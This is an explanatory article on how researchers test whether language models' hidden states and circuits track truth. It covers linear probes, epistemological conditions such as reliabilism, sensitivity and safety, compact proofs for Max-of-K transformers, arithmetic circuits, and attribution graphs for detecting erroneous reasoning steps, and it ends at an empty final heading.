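# Whether the internal processes of learned systems track truth, and how this is tested

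## What it means for an internal process to track truth

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. When a model outputs "Paris is in France", the output alone doesn't show whether anything inside the model depends on that being true. "Paris" and "France" often appear close together in text, and a network that had learned only this pattern would produce the same sentence as one that had stored where Paris is.

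Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to tell such cases apart by examining the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Philosophers have worked for much longer on a human version of the problem, which is how knowing something differs from merely happening to be right about it. Several of their answers concern the process behind a belief, or how the belief would vary with the facts, and these translate fairly directly into experiments.

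### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Every layer then revises each list in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, so the list at "France" can include information from an earlier "Paris". In the second step, a small network transforms each list separately. Each step adds its result to the existing list, which lets information carry over from one layer to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

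A hidden state is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable weights, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." is about eight tokens long, so reading it once produces about 256 hidden states. Most of these cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. Attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "Paris" cannot depend on which country follows. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) therefore takes its hidden states from the full stop, where information from the whole sentence is available.

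### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates some property of the input. To build one for truth, an experimenter collects statements with known labels, runs the model on each, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and fits a formula that separates the true statements from the false ones. Poulis and colleagues use a logistic probe:

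p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w until true statements come out near 1 and false ones near 0. Geometrically, each hidden state is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and w gives a direction in that space. The probe measures how far along this direction a point lies. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call w a truth direction.

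A good fit to the training statements proves very little, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can reproduce almost any labelling of a few thousand statements, even a random one. The probe therefore has to be scored on statements that were not used in training. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.5 and 0.1, the true statement has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. A score near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but gives the false statements the higher values.

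A high score on fresh statements shows that an observer can decode the information from the hidden state, but not that the network uses it. An engineer could estimate a car's speed from the hum of its tyres, even though the hum does not move the car. Hidden states likewise carry by-products of earlier computation, and later layers may not use the direction that the probe has found. A sufficiently powerful probe could also learn to judge truth itself. A hidden state usually records which city and which country a sentence mentions, so such a probe could learn the geography and appear to detect truth in a network that had never computed it. A linear probe is much less able to do this, which is a good reason to prefer one.

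Testing for use requires changing a hidden state partway through the network's run on a sentence and letting the computation continue. One method adds a multiple of w to the hidden state of a false statement and checks whether the model now outputs "true" when prompted for a verdict. Another, activation patching, copies a hidden state from a run on a true sentence into a run on a matching false one. If the output changes, and changes much less when the experimenter adds a random vector of the same length instead, then something along w affects what the network does.

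Interventions also have weaknesses. Pushing a network's activations too far along a direction can put the network into a state that no real sentence would produce. The changed output then shows what the direction can do, but not what it ordinarily does. A push that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

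A probe learns whatever property its labels mark, and the labels in this literature mark different properties. When a model reads the statement "37 + 15 = 52", the label comes from arithmetic and is the same for every model. Internal information about whether such a statement is true is a truth signal. When the model is instead asked for the sum of 37 and 15, the label records whether its answer on that occasion was right, so a different model might get a different label. Internal information about whether the model's own answer is right is a correctness signal.

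Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of inputs from the truth of outputs and study only inputs. They nevertheless use "truthfulness" and "correctness" as synonyms, so a paper's title is a poor guide to which signal it measured. A model could have a clean truth signal for statements a user gives it but no signal that marks its own mistakes, or the reverse. In practice the two may overlap, since a model's answer becomes part of the text it processes next.

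Truth probes and correctness probes can also be misinterpreted in different ways. A truth probe may be detecting how familiar a sentence sounds. A correctness probe can score well by detecting that a question is about a famous place, because models tend to answer those questions correctly. In that case it measures the difficulty of the question and contains no information about the particular answer.

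### Being right and knowing

Much of the twentieth-century discussion of knowledge started from the account that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the case of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. The coin does land tails, so his belief was true, but he did not know that it would.

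*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can be true by luck even when it is well justified. In one example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith had good reason to believe his conclusion, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

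One response is to look at how beliefs are formed. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that the processes people regard as bad ways to form a belief, such as wishful thinking and hasty generalisation, produce error a large proportion of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. He proposed that a belief is justified when it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a view now known as process reliabilism. Someone who thinks they have seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look from 30 yards than after a glimpse at a great distance, because beliefs from long-distance glimpses are wrong more often. For reasoning and memory, Goldman required only conditional reliability, meaning that the outputs are mostly true when the inputs are true, so reasoning does not count as unreliable because a false premise led to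 a false conclusion.

On this view the believer does not need to know that the process is reliable, or to be able to defend the belief. A person can have forgotten all the evidence for something and still be justified in believing it. That makes reliabilism an obvious theory to hold up against a neural network, where an outsider can study the process in detail and the system's own account of its reasons may be worth little. (Whether a network has beliefs in the first place is a further question.)

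A reliable process can still produce a belief that is true partly by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which Henry drives through a county full of barn facades, which look exactly like barns from the road, and happens to look at the one real barn. Henry's eyesight is as reliable as anyone's, and his belief that he sees a barn is true, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge.

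Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from a 1981 book, dealt with such cases by requiring that if the thing were not true, the person would not believe it. Philosophers now call this condition sensitivity. If someone believes there is a tree in their garden, and would not believe it had nobody planted one, the belief is sensitive. Henry's belief fails the condition, at least if a facade would have stood in the barn's place, because he would still have believed he was seeing a barn. Nozick added a second condition, that if the thing were true the person would believe it, and said that a belief which meets both "tracks the truth".

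The usual statement of sensitivity holds fixed the method by which a belief is formed, because otherwise the condition wrongly excludes some cases of knowledge. Suppose a grandmother sees her grandson running about and correctly believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet she clearly knows he is well, because she can see him. With the method held fixed, the test is whether she would still believe he was well if he were ill and she were looking at him.

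Safety reverses the conditional. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes to Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa the shared idea that a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. For example, someone glances at a clock at noon and forms the true belief that it is twelve, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If they had looked a few minutes later, the same method would have produced a false belief, so their belief is unsafe.

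Safety and sensitivity give the same result in the clock case, but they can differ when the possibility of error is remote. A person who believes that no demon is deceiving them would still believe it if one were, so the belief is not sensitive, but it is safe if there is no real danger of demons. Anyone who makes sensitivity a requirement for knowledge has to accept that George knows he has hands and does not know that he is not the handless victim of a demon. Most epistemologists now reject the requirement for that reason. Their objection is about what counts as knowledge, so experiments can still use sensitivity to describe one way in which a state can depend on a fact.

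In mathematics, it makes no sense to ask what someone would believe if a truth were false, because there is no possible situation in which 37 + 15 is anything but 52. Pritchard's version of safety still applies, because it asks whether the same method could easily have led to a different belief that is false. If a pupil gets 52 by a muddled rule that fails on 38 + 15, the belief is unsafe even though it could not have been false.

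### Reliability of what, and where

Reliability can be written as a conditional probability:

P(belief is true | produced by process type T, in circumstances D)

The number can change a great deal depending on which T and D someone chooses. For example, Smith might look out of the window on a sunny afternoon and form the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) points out that this one event is a case of perception, of vision, and of seeing a maple in sunshine, and each of these types has its own rate of success. Goldman had already noticed the extreme case, a type so narrow that it occurs only once and is therefore either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The difficulty of saying which type counts is known in philosophy as the generality problem, and it also arises for networks. T could be "whatever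 the model does with a sentence about geography" or one specific route for retrieving the country of a well-known city.

The choice of D matters just as much. Goldman imagined a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but he was unsure whether it would justify beliefs. One solution he considered was to count only environments that nobody has arranged to make the beliefs true.

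For a network, D is in effect the test set, so its reliability depends on which statements the test set contains. Suppose a system marks every statement it receives as true. Its reliability is 0.95 on a collection in which 95 statements out of 100 are true, but 0.5 on a collection that is half false, even though the system hasn't changed. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both, because every true statement ties with every false one and ties count as half. AUROC should therefore not be read as a measure of reliability, since it doesn't depend on the proportion of true statements in the collection or on the threshold for marking a statement true.

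That system is also completely insensitive. A process can be highly reliable over a favorable range of cases even if its output doesn't depend on the facts at all. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes global reliability, which concerns a process across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which concerns situations close to the one at hand. Goldman's theory of justification deals with global reliability, while sensitivity and safety are both local.

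### Turning the conditions into experiments

Each of these ideas suggests a kind of test. Pairing ideas with tests helps organise the evidence, though the experimenters mostly did not have Nozick or Goldman in mind. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) takes a similar approach, restating five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models and examining whether it is feasible to evaluate a model against them. The pairing here concerns processes inside the network and does not assume that passing a test amounts to knowledge.

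The natural test for sensitivity is a minimal pair, two inputs that are as alike as possible except that one is true and the other false. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Germany" have the same length, grammar and topic, but Paris also appears with France more often than with Germany in ordinary text. Adding "not" to both sentences separates truth from this association, because the sentence about Germany becomes the true one. A signal that tracks only the association between city and country will get both negated sentences wrong.

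Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements, probes of the same kind had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, but in the middle layers they worked on both kinds of statement. The early probes had apparently picked up some surface feature, which would have been mistaken for truth without the negated statements. The layer numbers mean little for the strongest systems of late 2026, which are far larger, but models of any size need to be tested with negated statements as a control.

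A minimal pair also differs from what Nozick described in a way that is easy to miss. His condition keeps the statement and changes the world. The experiment keeps the world and changes the statement. If France ceded Paris to Germany tomorrow, a model that had finished training and had no access to news would compute exactly the same hidden states as before. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes this the centre of an argument about models that work from text alone. Their dependence on the facts is inherited: people looked at maps and corrected one another's mistakes, some of that survived in the text they wrote, and training on the text passed it on. A fresh change in the world has no path to the output unless someone adds one, such as a search tool. (When Reynolds writes of "truth-tracking" he means patterned support for getting things right, and he separates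 this explicitly from Nozick's conditions.)

If a trained network is held fixed, nothing in it depends on where Paris is. If its training can vary, something in it may well depend on where Paris is, because the training text would have been different if Paris had always been German. Researchers can approximate that difference by training a network on altered documents. A minimal pair tests only whether the fixed network responds differently to statements that fit the facts and statements that do not.

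To test for safety, an experimenter makes small changes that should not matter, such as rewording the statement, putting an instruction in front of it or swapping in another city, and checks whether the signal still matches the truth. Philosophers have not agreed on how close a possibility must be to count, so experimenters have no settled standard for which variations to include, but the list of variations they tried shows what they chose. This test is also the more useful one for arithmetic, because experimenters cannot make a true sum false but can try neighbouring sums.

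Process reliabilism requires examining the process. Circuit analysis tries to do this by identifying the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out a given computation, then removing or altering those parts to test the account. It can supply a T that does not depend on the score, because a researcher who knows how a network gets its answer can work out which inputs its method should fail on, and then check.

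Models can produce correct outputs through very different internal processes. Poulis and colleagues gave their models statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." With only two cities, a model can check the claim without counting, by looking up both and comparing them. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones in the early to middle layers, as they did for simple facts. With lists of five or six cities, where this shortcut is not available, the separation appeared much later. Poulis and colleagues infer from this timing that the model was not counting in the two-city case. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Confirming it would require finding the components that do the comparing and showing that the verdict changes without them.

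## A small network whose accuracy is proved from its mechanism

If a network is small enough, researchers can find the components that produce its answers and prove how often the answers are right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for transformers that output the largest of K whole numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In their main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each transformer had a single layer, with one attention step but not the small network that usually follows it.

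Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these transformers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Each training run used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs, so they cannot simply have memorised the answers.

### How the network finds the largest number

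The network gives its answer at the last of the four positions. Attention computes a score s for each of the four numbers and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of number i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and hardly at all on its position or on which number comes last. The score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so a number gets roughly 3.4 times (e^1.24) the weight of a number smaller by 1.

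Attention then copies the input numbers. Each number contributes a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer, scaled by the weight it received. In nearly every list, the highest value is the one for the number itself, which exceeds the others by 21.7 on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this affects the largest number only when all four are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

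The remaining paths through the network add something close to noise. The last number also affects the answer directly, by a route that skips attention, but these contributions are only about 2.5 in size. Positions matter even less. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

For the input 23, 41, 8, 40, the network gives 41 a weight of 0.775 and 40 a weight of 0.225, a ratio of 3.4. The numbers 23 and 8 each get less than a billionth. With the average lead of 21.7, copying adds about 16.8 in favour of the answer 41 and about 4.9 in favour of 40, so the network outputs 41 by a margin of about 12.

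By the same arithmetic, the network probably errs most often on inputs like 40, 41, 40, 40. The three 40s together get nearly as much weight as the 41, whose lead shrinks to about 1.5, and the direct route could reverse that lead.

### What the proof establishes

The theorem for each network is that its accuracy over all inputs is at least b, where b is a number calculated from its weights. The proof has two parts. Gross and colleagues first show mathematically that a particular calculation, applied to any network of this design, never gives a result above the network's true accuracy. They then run the calculation on the network in question. The result is valid even if they have misunderstood how the network works, because a mistaken interpretation only makes b lower. (They leave the small differences between exact and computer arithmetic to future work.)

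The simplest way to calculate the network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives an exact answer and requires no understanding of how the network works. For inputs of four numbers, the longest for which Gross and colleagues could feasibly do this, it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. For 20 numbers it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as were used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

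A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right when the input contains 41, a final 40 and two 23s, and also when it contains 41, a final 40 and two 8s, then it must be right with one 23 and one 8, because a mixture of the two cases cannot be worse than the worse one. The actual theorem also allows for the worst ordering. The calculation therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three distinct numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

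Still shorter proofs use the finding that weight rises steeply with size. If the largest number is several steps above the rest, the others get so little weight that it hardly matters which they are, and one worst-case check covers them all. When the largest number is only one step ahead, a single competitor can in the worst case do more harm than copying the right number does good, so the proof simply counts many such inputs as errors. Gross and colleagues combined ideas like this into 100 variants, which with the cubic proof and the exhaustive check makes 102 strategies. Some representative results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

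| How the proof works | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Group together all numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Also approximate the attention scores by their main pattern | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Also bound the remaining attention error without multiplying matrices together | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

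The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points below the accuracy found that way. It also extends to longer inputs. On 604 other networks, trained to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, it proved average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, in under two minutes.

In principle, the proofs in the last two rows of the table need less computation for the attention part. But Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for copying, so the total computation barely changes while the bound gets much worse.

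Shorter proofs give weaker bounds on the network's accuracy because they consider its parts separately. Suppose that one part contributes y to a total, another contributes −y, and y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the total is at least −10. Accounting for how the parts vary together recovers some of the loss. One such adjustment, which averages out a quantity that barely varies before taking the worst case, raised the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with almost no extra computation.

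The bound therefore tests the interpretation as well as the network. The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. Among proofs of one type, which all have about the same length, the bound tended to be higher for networks in which the main pattern was more dominant and the simplified description was therefore more accurate.

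A test like this is useful because interpretations can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recall two published accounts of the same model that both looked valid but described incompatible mechanisms. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes account of many of the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Jaburi wrote part of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper, so this opinion is not entirely independent.

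The exhaustive check would have been enough for process reliabilism, since it measures reliability without any account of the process. The mechanism also explains why the network is usually right and shows which inputs it is likely to get wrong, such as 40, 41, 40, 40.

### Errors that compound

Gross and colleagues see the errors left by noise-like parts of a network's matrices as an especially serious obstacle for larger networks. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After they removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, multiplying the four remainders together gives errors that differ by at most 1.85 within a row. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its attention score, so the errors do little harm.

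A short proof has to avoid that multiplication, however, so it must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Multiplying the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch a vector gives an error bound of 43, and a cruder measure of size gives 2,732. The usable method that takes the least computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gives 97. If the proof must allow for an error of 97, it guarantees nothing when the two largest numbers are less than roughly 14 apart, and the accuracy it establishes falls to about 0.3.

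Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" because they know of no pattern that briefly explains why the errors stay small. They suspect that often no short explanation exists. If so, adding layers would make the problem worse even if every layer worked well. One remedy they suggest is to reason about how errors typically combine rather than how they combine in the worst case, but this would give a well-supported estimate instead of a guarantee.

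### Later proofs, and the distance to language models

The Max-of-K networks lack the second step of an ordinary transformer layer, which contains much of what makes these networks hard to analyse. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a one-layer transformer that has this step. The transformer adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into the second step and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together approximate an integral:

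∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, c is a candidate answer, k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of this integral. Yip and colleagues used this description to bound the approximation's error without running every input. Their bound covers only this step, not the whole network's accuracy.

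A common way to find a circuit in an image classifier is to remove components one at a time and keep each removal if the output hardly changes on some sample images. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used verification software instead of relying on samples. They compared the circuit with the full network on the same inputs and proved a bound on the difference between their outputs for every image in a small neighbourhood of the original. Across four datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful throughout the neighbourhood. All the certified circuits stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the certified search took about 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took a fraction of a second.

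These proofs show that a circuit agrees with its network, but not that the network is correct. If a classifier labels a horse as a dog, a perfectly faithful circuit does too. The guarantees also cover only inputs close to chosen images, while Gross and colleagues' bounds cover every possible input.

Attempts to do this for language models have had to prove narrower claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit that chooses whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark, in a model the size of GPT-2 small (an early language model with 12 layers). The proof covers 1,280 fixed prompts. To make it possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced the relevant attention components with short hand-checkable programs, so the proof applies to a modified model. For a very similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit matched the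 required behaviour exactly only when it kept all 144 attention components, so the method did not isolate a smaller set of attention components that could do the task.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simpler stand-in networks that researchers train to translate a model's hidden states into readable features. Using unmodified open models of up to about two billion weights, they proved limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the real computation when the input is reworded. They had to treat each layer separately because verification software cannot yet handle a full model. Even after they retrained one GPT-2 stand-in to be easier to verify, they could guarantee for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would survive rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym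 changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

The survey of related work in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise lists the methods of Gross and colleagues and of Hadad and colleagues among those that still operate on small models. Faster verification software would help, but it would not define the right answer. A one-line program can compute the right answer to Max-of-K for any input, but nobody has such a program for deciding whether an English sentence is true.

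In Max-of-K, unlike the case of Paris and France, the input contains the relevant fact, so changing 41 to 39 changes both the input and the right answer. There are also finitely many inputs, so Gross and colleagues could cover all of them and count each one equally. For a proof about sentences, someone would first have to decide which sentences to include and how much weight to give each.

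## Arithmetic and reasoning steps: circuits behind right and wrong answers

As a test case, arithmetic in a language model falls between Max-of-K and ordinary sentences. A calculator can check every answer, but the model has billions of weights and learned to add from general text. Researchers have looked for the parts of the model that produce its answers, and for differences between the computations behind right and wrong ones, rather than proving how accurate the model is.

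### Addition by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000, so it produces the whole answer at once. The researchers found that the models use many individual neurons (units in the small network that forms the second step of each layer) rather than a single procedure like the column addition taught in schools. Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the two numbers or in the result, and together they raise the scores of answers that fit.

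Several neurons help the model compute 42 + 212. One in the last layer is active when the result lies between about 240 and 270, and it most raises the scores of the numbers 250 to 259. A neuron in an earlier layer responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 42 and 212 do. The sum of two such numbers leaves a remainder of 4, and only 254 and 259 do so among the ten candidates. Other neurons respond to even numbers, and two even numbers have an even sum, so the answer must be 254. The model adds up small contributions from many neurons rather than ruling out candidates one by one, and it answers correctly if 254 has the highest total.

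Nikankin and colleagues located these neurons by activation patching. For example, they replaced one component's output on "226 − 68 =" with its output on "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less probable and 38 more probable, the component mattered. A few attention components copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the later layers compute the answer. With everything outside this circuit fixed at its average output, the model kept 96% of its performance. High performance required only 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total.

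The researchers then sorted the neurons into types, such as "result between 150 and 180" or "first number even". They assigned a neuron to a type if the type should cover at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most, and 91% of the neurons fitted some type. That figure is not very strong evidence on its own, because the researchers drew up the types after looking at the neurons. The interventions are more convincing. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums it should apply to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and generally did less harm to other sums. The researchers could also predict from a sum alone which neurons it would depend on. Switching those off did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from types that did not apply.

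In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the sums the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower for these sums. Some neurons failed to respond to a sum that fitted their pattern, or contributed too little to the right answer. Wrong answers therefore seem to come from the same process as right ones, much as the Max-of-K networks err when the largest number has too small a lead.

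Models that use this process can differ widely in accuracy. For numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B was right on 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions. The older Pythia-6.9B was right on only 30% and 4%, yet Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of neurons behind its correct answers.

Other researchers describe the mechanism differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews the dispute, including a proposed "Clock" algorithm that adds numbers by a kind of rotation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the different digits of the result, and concludes that models do more than apply heuristics. These accounts partly overlap, since a neuron that responds when the tens digit of the result is 5 fits both the heuristic and the digit-based descriptions. The models themselves may also differ. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), networks trained only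 on addition can use several strategies when the answer fits in one token, and the representation they develop depends on the training algorithm.

If a model internally supports the right answer even when it outputs a wrong one, a probe might be able to find the right answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested this on three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. From the hidden state at the equals sign, one probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time, although half of the model's answers were wrong. Detectors built from such probes predicted with similar accuracy whether the model's answer would be correct.

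The second probe might have learned to add the two numbers itself. If so, it should have worked at layer 5, where Sun and colleagues could already read the digits of both numbers, but they could read the sum accurately only in much deeper layers. Their cautious interpretation is that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the right answer and the probe cleans it up.

### An attribution graph for one reasoning step

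Longer problems take several steps, which models often write out as a chain of thought. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise wrong steps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reasoning from the computation behind them.

The researchers first trained a replacement, called a transcoder, for the small network in each layer. A transcoder learns to give the same output as the original network for the same input, but it uses 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active for a given token. Because so few are active, researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as multiplication.

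An attribution graph records how the active features influenced one another during a particular run. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most probable next tokens, along with error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. To calculate the links, the software holds attention and normalisation at the values they had in that run, which makes the remaining computation linear. The strength of the link from node i to node j is then

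wᵢⱼ = aᵢ · gᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is how active i was, and gᵢⱼ is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of j. The software traces the links back from the predicted tokens and keeps the part of the graph that accounts for most of the influence on them, for example 80%.

In the main experiments, the graph starts from the last token of a finished step. If the model has just written "7 * 14 = 98", the graph describes how it chooses what to write next. By then, a wrong step is already part of the text the model is reading, so these experiments don't clearly separate a truth signal from a correctness signal.

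Zhao and colleagues reduced each graph to a list of numbers. Some give the graph's size and the model's confidence, such as the number of active features and the probability of the top token. Others summarise how active the features were, how much influence they had and which layers they belonged to. The rest describe the pattern of links, including their density and the shortest path from input to output. None of these numbers captures what a feature means. Using labelled steps, they then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to recognise which combinations of numbers go with errors.

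### How well the graphs predict errors

The steps came from three kinds of problem: true/false expressions, arithmetic expressions, and school word problems from a collection called GSM8K. For the first two, Zhao and colleagues kept a step's label only when a program and a larger model (Llama 3.3 70B) agreed on it. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number should count as correct.

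The AUROC scores below compare the graphs with the best method based on the model's output probabilities or scores and the best method based on its hidden states:

| Problems | Steps that are wrong | Output-based | Hidden states | Graph before the step | Graph after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
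| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The graphs did better throughout, but when errors are rare, even a classifier that scores 0.92 raises many false alarms for each error it catches. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 steps, 120 of them wrong, it would catch about 114 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

The comparison with hidden states may also make the graphs look better than they are. The two simple probes used the average hidden state over a whole step, and on two of the three kinds of problem they worked best at layer 0, where hidden states contain only information about which tokens are present. On arithmetic they scored about 0.54. Sun and colleagues' probes read the hidden state at the equals sign just before the answer and did far better, with 80–90% accuracy on a roughly balanced set of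 steps from addition-only word problems. The failure of an averaged probe is therefore weak evidence that hidden states lack information about whether a step is correct. A better probe might still not match the graphs on Zhao and colleagues' steps, because their errors include mistakes in the order of operations, which addition-only problems don't test.

A classifier trained on one kind of problem transferred poorly to the others. When trained on arithmetic expressions, it scored 0.57 on word problems, below the output-based method. When trained on true/false expressions, it scored 0.44 on word problems, worse than guessing. The best transfer was from true/false to arithmetic expressions, at 0.70. Training on all three together gave 0.65, 0.91 and 0.71, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error. But there is little sign of a general pattern that marks a step as wrong.

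### Generated code and retrieved documents

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to programs that Gemma-2-2B-it wrote for short programming exercises, with one graph for each line of code. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, compared with 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59 for the best of the other methods.

He and colleagues regard the transfer between programming languages as evidence that faulty code has universal signs, but the transferred scores range only from 0.53 to 0.62. For C++, a hidden-state method that needs no training did as well as the best classifier transferred from another language.

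The labels are a larger problem. They come from another model, GPT-4o, rather than from running the programs. GPT-4o was told to mark a line wrong if it violated the task, and to mark every later line wrong too. A correct line therefore counts as an error if an earlier line was marked wrong, so a classifier can score better by detecting how far down the program a line is. The AUROC for Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute this rise to richer internal activity in longer programs, but a classifier that relied on line position could also improve in this way.

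*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3 8B Instruct answers questions that require combining several retrieved passages. The study built graphs of influence, with tokens rather than features as nodes, for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three collections, as labelled by another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Right answers tended to have longer chains of influence and more links, with influence less concentrated on a single token. A detector trained on half of the graphs and tested on the other half was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct.

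### Whether the structure reflects truth

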